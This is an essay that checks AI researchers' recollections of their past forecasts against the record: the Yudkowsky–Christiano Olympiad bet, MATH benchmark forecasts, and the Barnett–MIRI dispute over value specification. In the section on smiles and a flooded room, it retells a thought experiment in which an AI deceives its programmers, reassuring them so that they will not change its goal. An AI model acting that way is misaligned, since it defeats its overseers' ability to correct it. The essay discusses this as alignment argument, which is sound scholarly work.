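### Did Yudkowsky say "I don't know"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than twenty years, has been scathing about people who expected AGI around 2050. In an online argument about those forecasts, a critic disputed the idea that Yudkowsky himself had only ever answered "I don't know". The critic cited his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan and a remark about kindergarten, and noted that he had attacked late dates much more often than early ones. The critic inferred from this that Yudkowsky's median for AI capable of destroying humanity was about 2028 to 2030.

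Yudkowsky and Caplan made the bet in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The chance of the world ending at which Yudkowsky would break even depends on how much he discounts future money. It is 50% if he values money equally at both dates, which supports the critic's reading, but 35% if he discounts future money by 2% a year. At about 5.5% a year, the deal is worth taking as an ordinary loan even if the chance is zero. Yudkowsky also joked that he was using Caplan's excellent record of winning bets to protect the world. The bet shows that he took the end of the world by 2030 seriously enough to bet on it publicly, but it doesn't reveal his median estimate.

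The kindergarten remark, from December 2022, is even harder to convert into a date. A child born that month would normally start kindergarten in autumn 2028, which is presumably how the critic arrived at 2028. But the critic described the remark both as being about children not living to see kindergarten and as pushback against very short timelines. If Yudkowsky meant that children would probably not get that far, his median was before late 2028, but if he meant that they had a reasonable chance, it could have been later. The remark was also a dark joke, so he probably didn't word it to match a specific probability.

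An essay that Yudkowsky published in December 2021 criticising Cotra's report is a better source than either. He wrote that he considered naming particular years harmful and had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities. This supports his account, as does his later complaint that people were trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". But he also conceded that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050, which at least partly supports the critic. "I don't know" fairly describes his refusal to name a year, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that he had no view about whether AGI was likely to come before 2050.

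### Shane Legg and Geoffrey Hinton

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in October 2023 that he had publicly maintained since 2009 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. His claim includes a probability, a year and a starting date, unlike most claims of this kind.

Legg's old blog supports his account. In December 2009 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. In an online interview in June 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of 2011 he said his prediction was unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution (a curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. The median of such a distribution is about 2027, so Legg's account is within a year of every version of his forecast.

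The phrase "the same prediction" is less accurate for the late dates. The log-normal curve puts the 90% point at about 2036, but Legg gave 2050 in the June interview. The interview used its own definition of human-level AI, which might explain some of the difference. The difference has little bearing on Legg's account, because he claimed only to have kept the 50% date.

The match is good evidence that Legg's forecast was stable, but weaker evidence that he has a good memory, because the blog posts were well known and he could reread them at any time. In an interview that same month, he traced his view back further, to reading Ray Kurzweil in about 2001. The 2009 post is not enough to confirm that. In it, Legg explained that he had arrived at 2028 by working through his beliefs more systematically than before. He may well have expected AGI in the 2020s since 2001, but he seems to have settled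 on 2028 later.

Hinton gave two versions of his former view within about six weeks. In March 2023, he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. At the start of May, he told The New York Times that he had expected machines smarter than people in 30 to 50 years "or even longer". The estimates could differ because he was describing different milestones or because he was speaking loosely.

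If we take his 2015 remark as 55 years and his view in March 2023 as 20, the recall shift would be 14% for a remembered 50 years, 71% for 30, and 100% for 20. "Even longer" could bring the shift down to zero. Ranges this wide would be consistent with almost any memory, accurate or not.

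## Do researchers describe accurately what they expected of language models?

Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do by a given year have already come true or failed, unlike most forecasts of AGI, so hindsight bias can affect how people remember them. The best-documented example is about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students from around the world get nine hours over two days to solve six problems.

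### The forecasts of Olympiad gold

In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued online with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother AI progress than Yudkowsky did. They wanted something concrete to disagree about, and someone mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was "at least 16%". Christiano started at 4%, then went through ten past Olympiads and found six where he could imagine a very good theorem prover winning gold. He wrote that he felt bad about the 4% and raised it to 8%. He kept 4% as his probability that AI would solve the single hardest problem.

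Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest won gold, under the usual time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. They bet credit, measured in bits, rather than money. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%. If Yudkowsky won, he would gain one bit (log₂(16/8) = 1). If Christiano won, he would gain about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13).

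In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Christiano therefore lost his bet on gold, and a commenter on his post reports that he confirmed the loss. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6, the hardest under his rules.

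Christiano had by then explained how the terms came about, in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet. He recalled that he had said less than 4% early on, raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs, and used 8% to define the bet. The 2021 discussion confirms both numbers and the order of events.

Christiano also recalled that Yudkowsky "didn't offer any further operationalization", meaning a more precise test. It is less clear whether this is accurate. In 2021 Yudkowsky had suggested testing the AI on past Olympiad problems that it had not trained on. Christiano's 2022 post quotes the first half of the sentence containing this suggestion but leaves out the suggestion itself. Christiano may have meant only that Yudkowsky proposed nothing more after the terms were written down, and the omission made no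 difference in the end.

Yudkowsky's forecast is easy to exaggerate now. He got to 16% by doubling the Metaculus figure, called it a minimum, and said he would need to look into the subject before going higher. In the same discussion he said it was hard to find anything he thought 75% likely within five years that Christiano thought only 25% likely. The record would support him if he now said that gold surprised him less than it surprised Christiano, but not if he said he had expected it.

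### Did superforecasters say 1%?

Yudkowsky brought up the Olympiad again in the comments on his 2025 post about Open Philanthropy, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that forecasters may tell a funder what it wants to hear. His example was that superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, had given AI a 1% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025.

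A commenter asked for a source and assumed that the figure came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In that tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022 (dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The tournament report gives 2025 as the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the year of the first gold. The commenter concluded that the superforecasters had given a gold by 2025 at least a 5% chance.

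The institute later published its own figures in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters had given the result a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

| Whose forecast | When made | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2021 | About 8% |
| Christiano, at first | November 2021 | 4% |
| Christiano, revised | November 2021 | 8% |
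| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% |
| Tournament experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% |
| The same superforecasters, as Yudkowsky recalled | Recalled in 2025 | 1% |
| The same superforecasters, as the commenter inferred | Inferred in 2025 | At least 5% |

Yudkowsky's figure was too low by a factor of 2.3, and the commenter's was too high by a factor of 2.2. Yudkowsky's was closer in percentage points.

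A group can have a 5th percentile of 2025 and still give gold by 2025 only a 2.3% chance, because the two statistics combine people's answers differently. A forecaster's 5th percentile is the year by which they see a 5% chance of the event. If the group's figure is the median of its members' years, as is common, then at least half of the members gave gold by 2025 a chance of 5% or more, but the others could have given it almost no chance.

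Suppose five forecasters put the probability of gold by 2025 at 7%, 5%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. Their median is 5%, so the group's 5th percentile is 2025. But their ordinary average is 3.7%, and their geometric mean, which gives more weight to very low answers, is 2.4%. Timing could also matter, because someone who sees a 5% chance by the end of 2025 sees a smaller chance by July. The institute doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated 2.3%, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

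The commenter had therefore quoted the report correctly but drawn too strong a conclusion from it. Yudkowsky made the same kind of error as Tetlock's experts, who remembered other people's forecasts as less accurate than they had been. But one number is not much evidence of a bias, and he may have rounded it or confused it with another forecast, such as the 1% chance the tournament's superforecasters gave that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. His general point that they thought gold very unlikely is true whether the figure is 1%, 2.3% or 5%.

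In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one reader thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would be closer to his own estimate, but wasn't sure. A few months later, the tournament's experts gave 8.6%, almost exactly his number. This is only weak support for his guess, since the experts were not a sample of AI academics.

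### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. A Google model then reached 50.3%.

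Steinhardt has since said several times that progress was much faster than predicted, for example in the abstract of a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he added that he and the experts he had spoken to had underestimated it too. His writing from August 2021 confirms that he had. He wrote then that he was surprised the forecasters had predicted as much as 52% for 2025, and that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. So he had openly been more pessimistic than the forecasters whose failure he later described.

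Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's students, who announced OpenAI's Olympiad result, gave a similar account in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. He recalled that Steinhardt had asked him in 2021 to forecast progress in mathematics by July 2025, and that he had predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. His memory of being less optimistic than others fits the record, since 30% is well below the forecasters' 52%, but confirming the 30% itself would take a dated copy of his forecast. If hindsight bias affected his memory, the number he remembers is probably too high, and his real forecast may have been even lower. But he was also telling a story about how far AI had come, and a low number makes that story better.

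Steinhardt also corrected a mistake about who had paid for the forecasts. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone who had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name and his university said they thought it had not funded the forecasts. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the search had failed because the money went directly to Hypermind, the forecasting company.

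### "Nobody expected this"

Accounts of a whole field's expectations are harder to check than one person's, because people can choose which forecasts to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade and that forecasts consistently underestimate near-term progress. This fits the MATH benchmark in 2022. It also fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four AI questions, and experts gave 24.6%.

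The word "consistently" fits later forecasts less well. Steinhardt says that almost everyone was surprised by MATH at first, but that the better forecasters adjusted quickly and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. The 421 people in Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 had a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, where the best score was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and about 7 points too high on a programming one. They are a clear exception, although most of them expected very capable AI soon, so they do not represent the whole field.

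Expectations can also change so quickly that a description that is correct for one date is wrong for another. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a list of median predicted dates for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. Someone who says "we thought it was twenty years away" could be right about July 2021 but far off about July 2022.

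The same article describes the 2025 result as unexpected, because prediction markets had put a low probability on gold that year. That may be accurate for prices just before the contest, but comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, apparently from about five months earlier, show traders buying at over 80%. The market opened at 58% in 2022, before an early trader pushed it down to 40%. Early prices in a play-money market are weak evidence, but some people clearly thought from the start that gold was much more likely than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did.

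Others overstated how predictable the headline result was. One person called it "obviously going to happen" and no reason for anyone paying attention to change their views. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues more carefully that the result realised a potential that earlier models already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, had solved one medium-difficulty problem when given four attempts and came fairly close on two more. That is evidence about what people could have foreseen, but to know whether any of them did foresee it, we have to check what they wrote before July 2025.

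### Language before science

Claims without numbers should be checked the same way, even if the results are less precise. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has conceded that the two of them did not predict that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", for example before it could match humans in general science ability. The concession appears in a footnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post about what these models imply for old arguments about human values.

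Bensinger's example is about the order in which abilities arrive, so a record could confirm it without containing any dates. The same footnote includes a possible record from 2010. Someone had written that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would try to remember the line.

Yudkowsky only endorsed the line, in a short and friendly reply to a joke, though a reader skimming the footnote could easily think he wrote it. He may also have meant a deeper kind of understanding than GPT-4 has. But it is hard to see why he would have liked the line if he had expected machines to write fluent English long before they could do much else. The reply supports Bensinger's account of Yudkowsky, but it can't confirm what Bensinger himself thought.

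Bensinger admits only a failure to predict what happened, but the 2010 reply suggests that Yudkowsky's view was closer to a prediction that it would not happen. The concession may therefore be a little too mild. It still goes against Bensinger's own interest, so he is unlikely to have invented the error.

### How sudden was the jump supposed to be?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recalls that Yudkowsky used to argue for a much more sudden jump in AI ability than people now describe. Shlegeris is clearly right about Yudkowsky's position in 2008. In a debate that year with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project would probably pull far ahead of the rest of the world at some point. He explained that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades.

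The 2021 debate with Christiano is harder to interpret because much of it concerned the economy. Yudkowsky listed several developments that he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. This means he still expected AI to become dangerous before it transformed the economy. But that could happen whether the final jump took an afternoon or two years, so the list does not show whether he still expected the jump to take only weeks or hours.

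In February 2022, Christiano put the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump of the kind Yudkowsky feared, at 30%. He wrote that Olympiad gold might raise it to 50%, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Someone who now says he had ruled out a sudden jump would be wrong.

These figures are useful because Christiano wrote them down before he knew the result. If he later says that the Olympiad changed his mind, a reader can compare the size of the change with the size he said it should be. He also wrote that a gold medal would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are working, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. Anyone who remembers the Olympiad as a test of whether progress is sudden or gradual is interpreting it in a way he explicitly rejected.

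By the time the result came in, even people who had followed the argument found it hard to reconstruct. One commenter had lost track of which underlying models the disagreement came from, and suggested that people had confused long timelines with smooth progress because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

### Foreseeing and doubting scaling

Scaling means improving AI mainly by using larger networks, more data and more computing power. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, says he wrote an internal document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He says he argued in it that computing power, data and a simple training goal matter more than clever techniques.

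His public work makes this plausible. In 2015 he was first author of a speech recognition paper that found errors fell by about 40% each time the training data grew tenfold. In 2018 he and Danny Hernandez published an analysis of how quickly the computing power used by the largest AI projects was growing. In January 2020 he co-wrote the paper that measured how language models improve with scale. He evidently took scaling seriously before most of his field did. But the first two publications aren't about language models, so they don't show what he expected of language models in 2017.

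People who believed in scaling at that time could also have low expectations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the 2025 Olympiad that when the company started, a general system winning gold had been a dream but "not one that felt very realistic to us". If both men remember correctly, a document from 2017 could have been right about the method while its readers doubted how much the method would achieve.

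Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of deep learning, has made the opposite kind of claim. In November 2024 he wrote that he had been warning for years that scaling would not continue forever, and cited an essay he had published in March 2022. The essay does contain that warning, but it also goes further. Its headline was "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and Marcus suggested in the essay that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns.

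Marcus's later summary is accurate about the direction of his view but leaves out the timing, which was its most testable part. The "perhaps already" he wrote a year before GPT-4 was a much riskier claim than "not forever", which would be true even if scaling stopped working in 2050. He did hedge the earlier claim, and he made the difference easy for readers to notice by citing the essay.

Amodei's claim about 2017 can't be checked in the same way as Marcus's account without a dated copy of the document. Anyone can read Marcus's essay, so it would be unfair to him to rate Amodei's account higher just because no one has found a mismatch between it and what Amodei wrote at the time.

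## What did early alignment researchers say about giving an AI human values?

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that people at MIRI had once expected one part of alignment to be hard, and that GPT-4 was now doing it fairly well. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, another senior figure at MIRI, replied that he had misunderstood them. The two sides argued about texts from 2007 to 2017, so readers can check much of what each side remembers.

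Barnett claimed that MIRI expected it to be hard to write into a computer an explicit function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would, and separately hard to make an AI care about maximising that function. He did not claim that MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values. He said so in a warning at the top of the post, and he complained that other critics had unfairly accused MIRI of expecting this.

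He then claimed that GPT-4 is evidence that getting such a function is easier than MIRI had suggested. He thought MIRI should therefore become somewhat more optimistic about alignment, but he wasn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values.

### Understanding, specifying and pursuing

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), asked readers to imagine rescuing their mother from a burning building with a machine that grants wishes. The same rescue, with a robot in place of the machine, separates three problems that people in this dispute often mixed up:

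- Understanding values: the robot can work out that you want your mother alive and unhurt, and not thrown from a window.
- Specifying values: you have a function that you can run yourself, which takes a description of any outcome and returns how good it is.
- Pursuing values: the robot actually tries to bring about the outcomes that you would call good.

Barnett separates specifying human values from understanding them because an AI could understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gives a reasonable answer when someone asks it which of two outcomes is better. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such questions of a model that also handles images, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

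Bensinger asked what a language model would add, since people can already ask a human. One commenter joked that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what is good, adding that nobody thinks this would solve part of alignment. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be built into the AI and follow its reasoning at every step.

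This disagreement is about whether GPT-4 helps with alignment, not what MIRI used to think, but it may explain why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. If a function you can consult is no real help, GPT-4 is good news only about AI's understanding of human values, which MIRI had never thought was the hard part. Soares described this happening to him when he tried to restate Barnett's argument. His first attempt reverted to the claim about understanding that Barnett had disowned. Barnett called the second attempt the closest to what he was arguing.

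Yudkowsky's reply was also mostly about that claim. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. He distinguished an AI's predictions from its preferences, and said that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. Barnett's function doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people can consult it regardless of the AI's own preferences. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky seemed to be arguing with a stock character representing earlier critics.

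### Five texts and two readings

Bensinger pointed out that more assurances from Yudkowsky and Soares would not convince readers who suspected MIRI of revising its history, so he went through Barnett's quotations one by one. The main texts were the 2007 essay, a 2013 essay by Bensinger, a paper by Soares on value learning, and talks by Yudkowsky in 2016 and Soares in 2017.

| Text | Barnett's reading | MIRI's reading |
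|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, 2007 | To wish safely, you must put all your judgments into the wish | A lot of information has to get into a system's preferences |
| Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care", 2013 | The AI follows the goal you wrote too exactly | Bensinger mostly agrees with Barnett |
| Soares's value learning paper, 2016 | Extracting human values from data is hard | An AI that understands you may still not do what you meant |
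| Yudkowsky's talk, 2016 | Badly specified goals are a main reason why alignment is hard | Goals that look fine in a weak AI fail in a strong one |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | Specifying a goal and getting an AI to maximise it are both hard | Even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that is safe to maximise |

#### The burning building

The "Outcome Pump" in the 2007 essay is a machine that resets time until the outcome you specified occurs. It does not take instructions in English, so you tell it to favour outcomes in which your mother is further from the centre of the building. It blows up the gas main and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

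Barnett's reading is natural, since the wish fails because the user has left most of their values out of it. The essay also supports Yudkowsky's reading. He wrote that all the judgments you would make have a finite Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them), and that finite does not mean small. This concerns how much information a safe wish needs. He did not argue anywhere in the essay that a sufficiently intelligent machine could not work out what you wanted.

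It is less clear how hard Yudkowsky thought it would be to supply the information. In a later comment, he put the amount at "13,333 bits or whatever", a placeholder for any number between a hundred and a billion. He added that, as far as the essay's argument goes, supplying it might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. That is consistent with the essay, but a reader in 2007 who had just seen every patch to the wish fail could hardly have concluded that the job might be easy.

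#### The genie that doesn't care

Bensinger's title became a slogan for MIRI's position that an AI will know what people want but have no reason to do it. Barnett reread the essay and found a somewhat different warning. In it, the AI cares a great deal about the utility function (the rule for scoring outcomes) that its programmers gave it. It maximises that function exactly, including any mistakes, without caring what the programmers meant.

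Bensinger agreed with this reading. He thought he would have endorsed the slogan's version at the time, but as far as he remembered, the essay doesn't make that point explicitly. He also said that some of the points it does make now seemed false or confusingly written, including the suggestion that people could give an AI a utility function they had written themselves. He wrote the essay soon after first learning about the subject and before he worked at MIRI, so it is weak evidence of MIRI's view, although he said some of the staff liked it.

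This is the dispute's clearest case of a later summary departing from the original text. People remembered the title, which fits MIRI's present argument better than the essay does.

#### The diamond maker

Barnett quoted a warning from Soares's paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger supplied the rest of the paragraph, which changes how the warning reads. According to Bensinger, Soares was discussing programmers who look inside an AI, find the part that models a person's preferences, and connect that part to the AI's own goals.

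The connection has to hold as the AI learns more about the world. Soares gives the example of an AI that is supposed to make diamonds and has been shown how to identify carbon atoms in its model of the world. If it then develops a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons, it might not find any carbon atoms there, and it would then no longer prefer any outcome over another. GPT-4 can answer ethical questions even though nobody has solved this problem, so the passage supports Barnett less than the short quotation suggests.

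The paper's abstract also includes a warning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Soares cited this line as a sign that he wasn't showing hindsight bias. The line is prominent and predates GPT-4 by years, so it is about as strong as archival evidence can be that he never expected AI to fail at understanding. But it does not refute Barnett's actual claim, because an AI's understanding of its designers is not a function that the designers can run.

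MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a 2017 version, has evidence for both Barnett and MIRI's defenders. It says that building a system smart enough to figure out the intended goals isn't enough, which supports the defenders' account. It also says that putting the operators' full intentions into machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", which supports Barnett's. The agenda compares the problem to recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write down a rule for that, but people can build a system that learns one from examples, and MIRI hoped an AI could learn values in the same way.

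GPT-4 learned from examples, so it isn't evidence that writing the rule by hand was easier than the researchers thought. If anything, it supports their advice to try learning. Barnett's argument holds only if they also expected learning to be hard, and the cat comparison doesn't show how hard they expected it to be.

#### Smiles and a flooded room

In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a story about an AI that maximises smiles. At first it makes people happy. As it gets smarter, it proposes injecting them with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then looks for ways to make people's brains produce opiates. By then it understands the programmers well enough to realise they would object and change its goal, so it behaves in a way that reassures them.

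Barnett is right that the programmers' mistake in the story is a badly specified goal, and Bensinger is right that the AI speaks good English and knows the programmers would object. These points are compatible, because a better goal would have prevented the disaster but better understanding would not have. The story doesn't show how good the goal would have to be.

Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and making sure the part of the system that maximises is correctly connected to the result of that process.

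That strongly supports Barnett's view that MIRI saw two jobs. Bensinger replied that the broom example was meant to show that even for a small task it is hard to define a goal that is safe to maximise, and that no obvious patch fixes this. He said it was never meant to show an AI misunderstanding the word "fill", and he took the confusion as a sign that the example "might not be very useful". Barnett conceded that Soares was talking about more than putting information into an AI's beliefs, but still thought the talk as a whole was partly about specification.

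### How good would the function have to be?

Barnett said he couldn't find a short, crisp definition of value specification in MIRI's writing. The nearest thing was a three-sentence page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment. The page describes "value identification" as pinpointing valuable outcomes "to an advanced agent". Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI for years, wasn't sure whether this meant pinpointing them in the agent's beliefs or in its goals.

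Barnett's best evidence is another Arbital page, which he assumes Yudkowsky wrote. According to this page, people would ideally want a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". Such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", but as of 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal for getting one that others had not immediately rejected. Barnett cited this passage after Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered an explicit value function an important part of alignment.

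The two statements conflict if they are about the same function, but they may not be. Bensinger was responding to Barnett, who had defined the function as one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. "True intended" value "in all its glory" sounds much more demanding. Yudkowsky's long-term proposal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, was roughly to aim for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In 2008 he wrote that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases of "good" and would need "full-fledged moral arguments to figure them out". One commenter concluded that Barnett meant the values people express when asked, while MIRI meant the values they would reach after much thought.

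Barnett made the good point in reply that Yudkowsky had also recommended starting with an AI that performs limited tasks, which would not need a full account of morality. According to another Arbital page, describing a task such as curing cancer without killing patients is "still difficult", though possibly simpler than describing all of human value. Most of what such a description has to include is common sense. So there is some evidence that MIRI expected it to be hard to reach even a standard that GPT-4 nearly meets, at least when the question is in text.

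#### Answering well and optimising safely

The standard also depends on what the function is for. Soares argued that the hard part of value specification is finding something that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as hard as it can, rather than knowing to call for help when someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

A function might rate 999 of every 1,000 outcomes correctly but give the highest rating to the other one, which is terrible. Someone who checks its ratings of ten outcomes has about a 1% chance of finding a mistake, but a system that searches a million outcomes for the highest rating will find about a thousand of these terrible ones. The function could therefore pass any reasonable test of moral judgment and still be disastrous to maximise.

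Barnett's own definition changed on this point. When he quoted his post in his first reply to Yudkowsky, the definition was a function that reflects human values "with high fidelity". The post now adds that it is a utility function "that can be optimized safely". In a footnote, he still defines the problem by whether the function's judgments match those of ordinary people. GPT-4 is decent evidence about the footnote's version but much weaker evidence about the main text's, because answering questions sensibly doesn't show that the answers would stay sensible under a determined search for high scores.

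#### Why complexity mattered

Barnett also asked why Yudkowsky would have stressed the complexity of human values if that complexity had nothing to do with how hard it is to make an AI care about them. He argued that, given a good function, the AI would only need to care about maximising that function, which is simple to point to.

One participant answered by separating two arguments based on the complexity of human values. The first is that people don't know how to steer an AI's values, so it will end up with fairly arbitrary ones, which are unlikely to match values as complicated as ours. The second is that complicated values are harder to point to. A function helps with the second problem but not the first.

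But another commenter observed that the argument from chance hardly needs complexity. If a set of values takes N bits to describe, a random string of that length has a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of being right. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million, so even very simple values would be unlikely to come up. This supports Barnett a little, because the emphasis on complexity makes more sense if MIRI also thought that pointing to values was hard. Yudkowsky's own explanation was that getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and more so when the thing is complicated.

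### What each side conceded

Bensinger conceded that the phrase "value specification" was confusingly vague and suspected that MIRI's use of it had been "needlessly confusing". He recalled that MIRI had reluctantly adopted it in 2014 for whatever part of alignment would remain if people could already get an AI to reliably maximise diamonds. The staff saw this remainder as a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem.

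Soares thought he had said that being able to aim an AI at a chosen target, such as diamonds, was 80% or more of the problem, and picking the right target less than 20%. He added that he was "probably on the record about this somewhere". Barnett had already quoted an earlier post in which Soares said he had "long said" that most of the problem was aiming an AI at anything. That post is also a retrospective account, so it can't confirm his recollection. The 2017 talk mentions both tasks but doesn't divide the difficulty between them.

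He also explained why the archive might give the wrong impression. When he wanted to convince people that there was a problem, he usually started with the fragility of human values, because that was the easiest step for most audiences, and left the parts he considered harder for later. This explanation is believable, and readers could test it by comparing MIRI's introductory talks with its technical papers. The abstract of the value learning paper fits it, since its warning is about how an AI would act.

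Another of his recollections would be harder to check. Soares remembered a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022 with people from OpenAI, or maybe Anthropic, who suggested testing whether language models struggle with ethical questions. He said he had predicted that the models would find such questions no harder than others. If so, GPT-4's answers should not have surprised him much. He gave no record of the conversation, but the other people in it might remember it.

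Yudkowsky conceded that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4 and so hadn't worded its old explanations to prevent misreadings that became tempting only after its release. He wished all his past conversations were in one archive so he could show how often he had distinguished prediction from preference. Bensinger's admission about the early arrival of language ability predated this discussion.

About a year later, Barnett wrote that he still agreed with the content of his post, but that he had been too careless with his language and that replying within MIRI's framing had been a mistake. He restated his main idea as the claim that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a stated goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This claim is clearer, but it concerns a much larger group and is mainly about behaviour, so evidence for it would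 not establish his original claim about MIRI.

Some readers had already objected to the idea that models do what people mean. The writer Gwern reported asking ChatGPT every week for a poem that doesn't rhyme and almost always getting one that did, even though the model could identify which words rhymed. By late 2024, it succeeded closer to half the time. An unwanted rhyme is much less serious than a flooded room, but it shows that a model can correctly interpret a request and still not follow it.

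### The preface of 2024

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface to his 2007 essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had once expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He said that its example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that he would have used an AI in the example if he had meant to show what AI can't do. He explained that the essay's point was the complexity of human values, which in his larger argument bears on what an AI would have to want.

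The preface is right that the essay never says a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Barnett, who wasn't sure whether the preface was aimed at him, replied that he had never said this either. He said the essay portrayed a problem of "outer alignment", a term for choosing the right objective, as opposed to getting an AI to adopt it. Yudkowsky called this "ahistorical and unYudkowskian", since someone else had invented the term years after the essay. Barnett said he was using it only as a label for something already in the essay.

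Historians often describe old texts in new words, and doing so is legitimate. But the term "outer alignment" is paired with "inner alignment" and implies that the two can be solved separately. Yudkowsky didn't accept that division, so the label misrepresents his view of the problem.

Other readers objected to Yudkowsky's remark in the preface that the example isn't literally about AI. The remark is true, since the Outcome Pump is not an AI, but someone who reads only the preface could easily misunderstand the essay's purpose. The essay is about "genies" in general, which Yudkowsky sorted partly by how powerful and intelligent they are, and he compared patching a wish to programming an expert system one fact at a time. In another comment under the essay, a reader assumed that its lessons about genies were meant for AI. Yudkowsky called the essay a "parable" in 2024.

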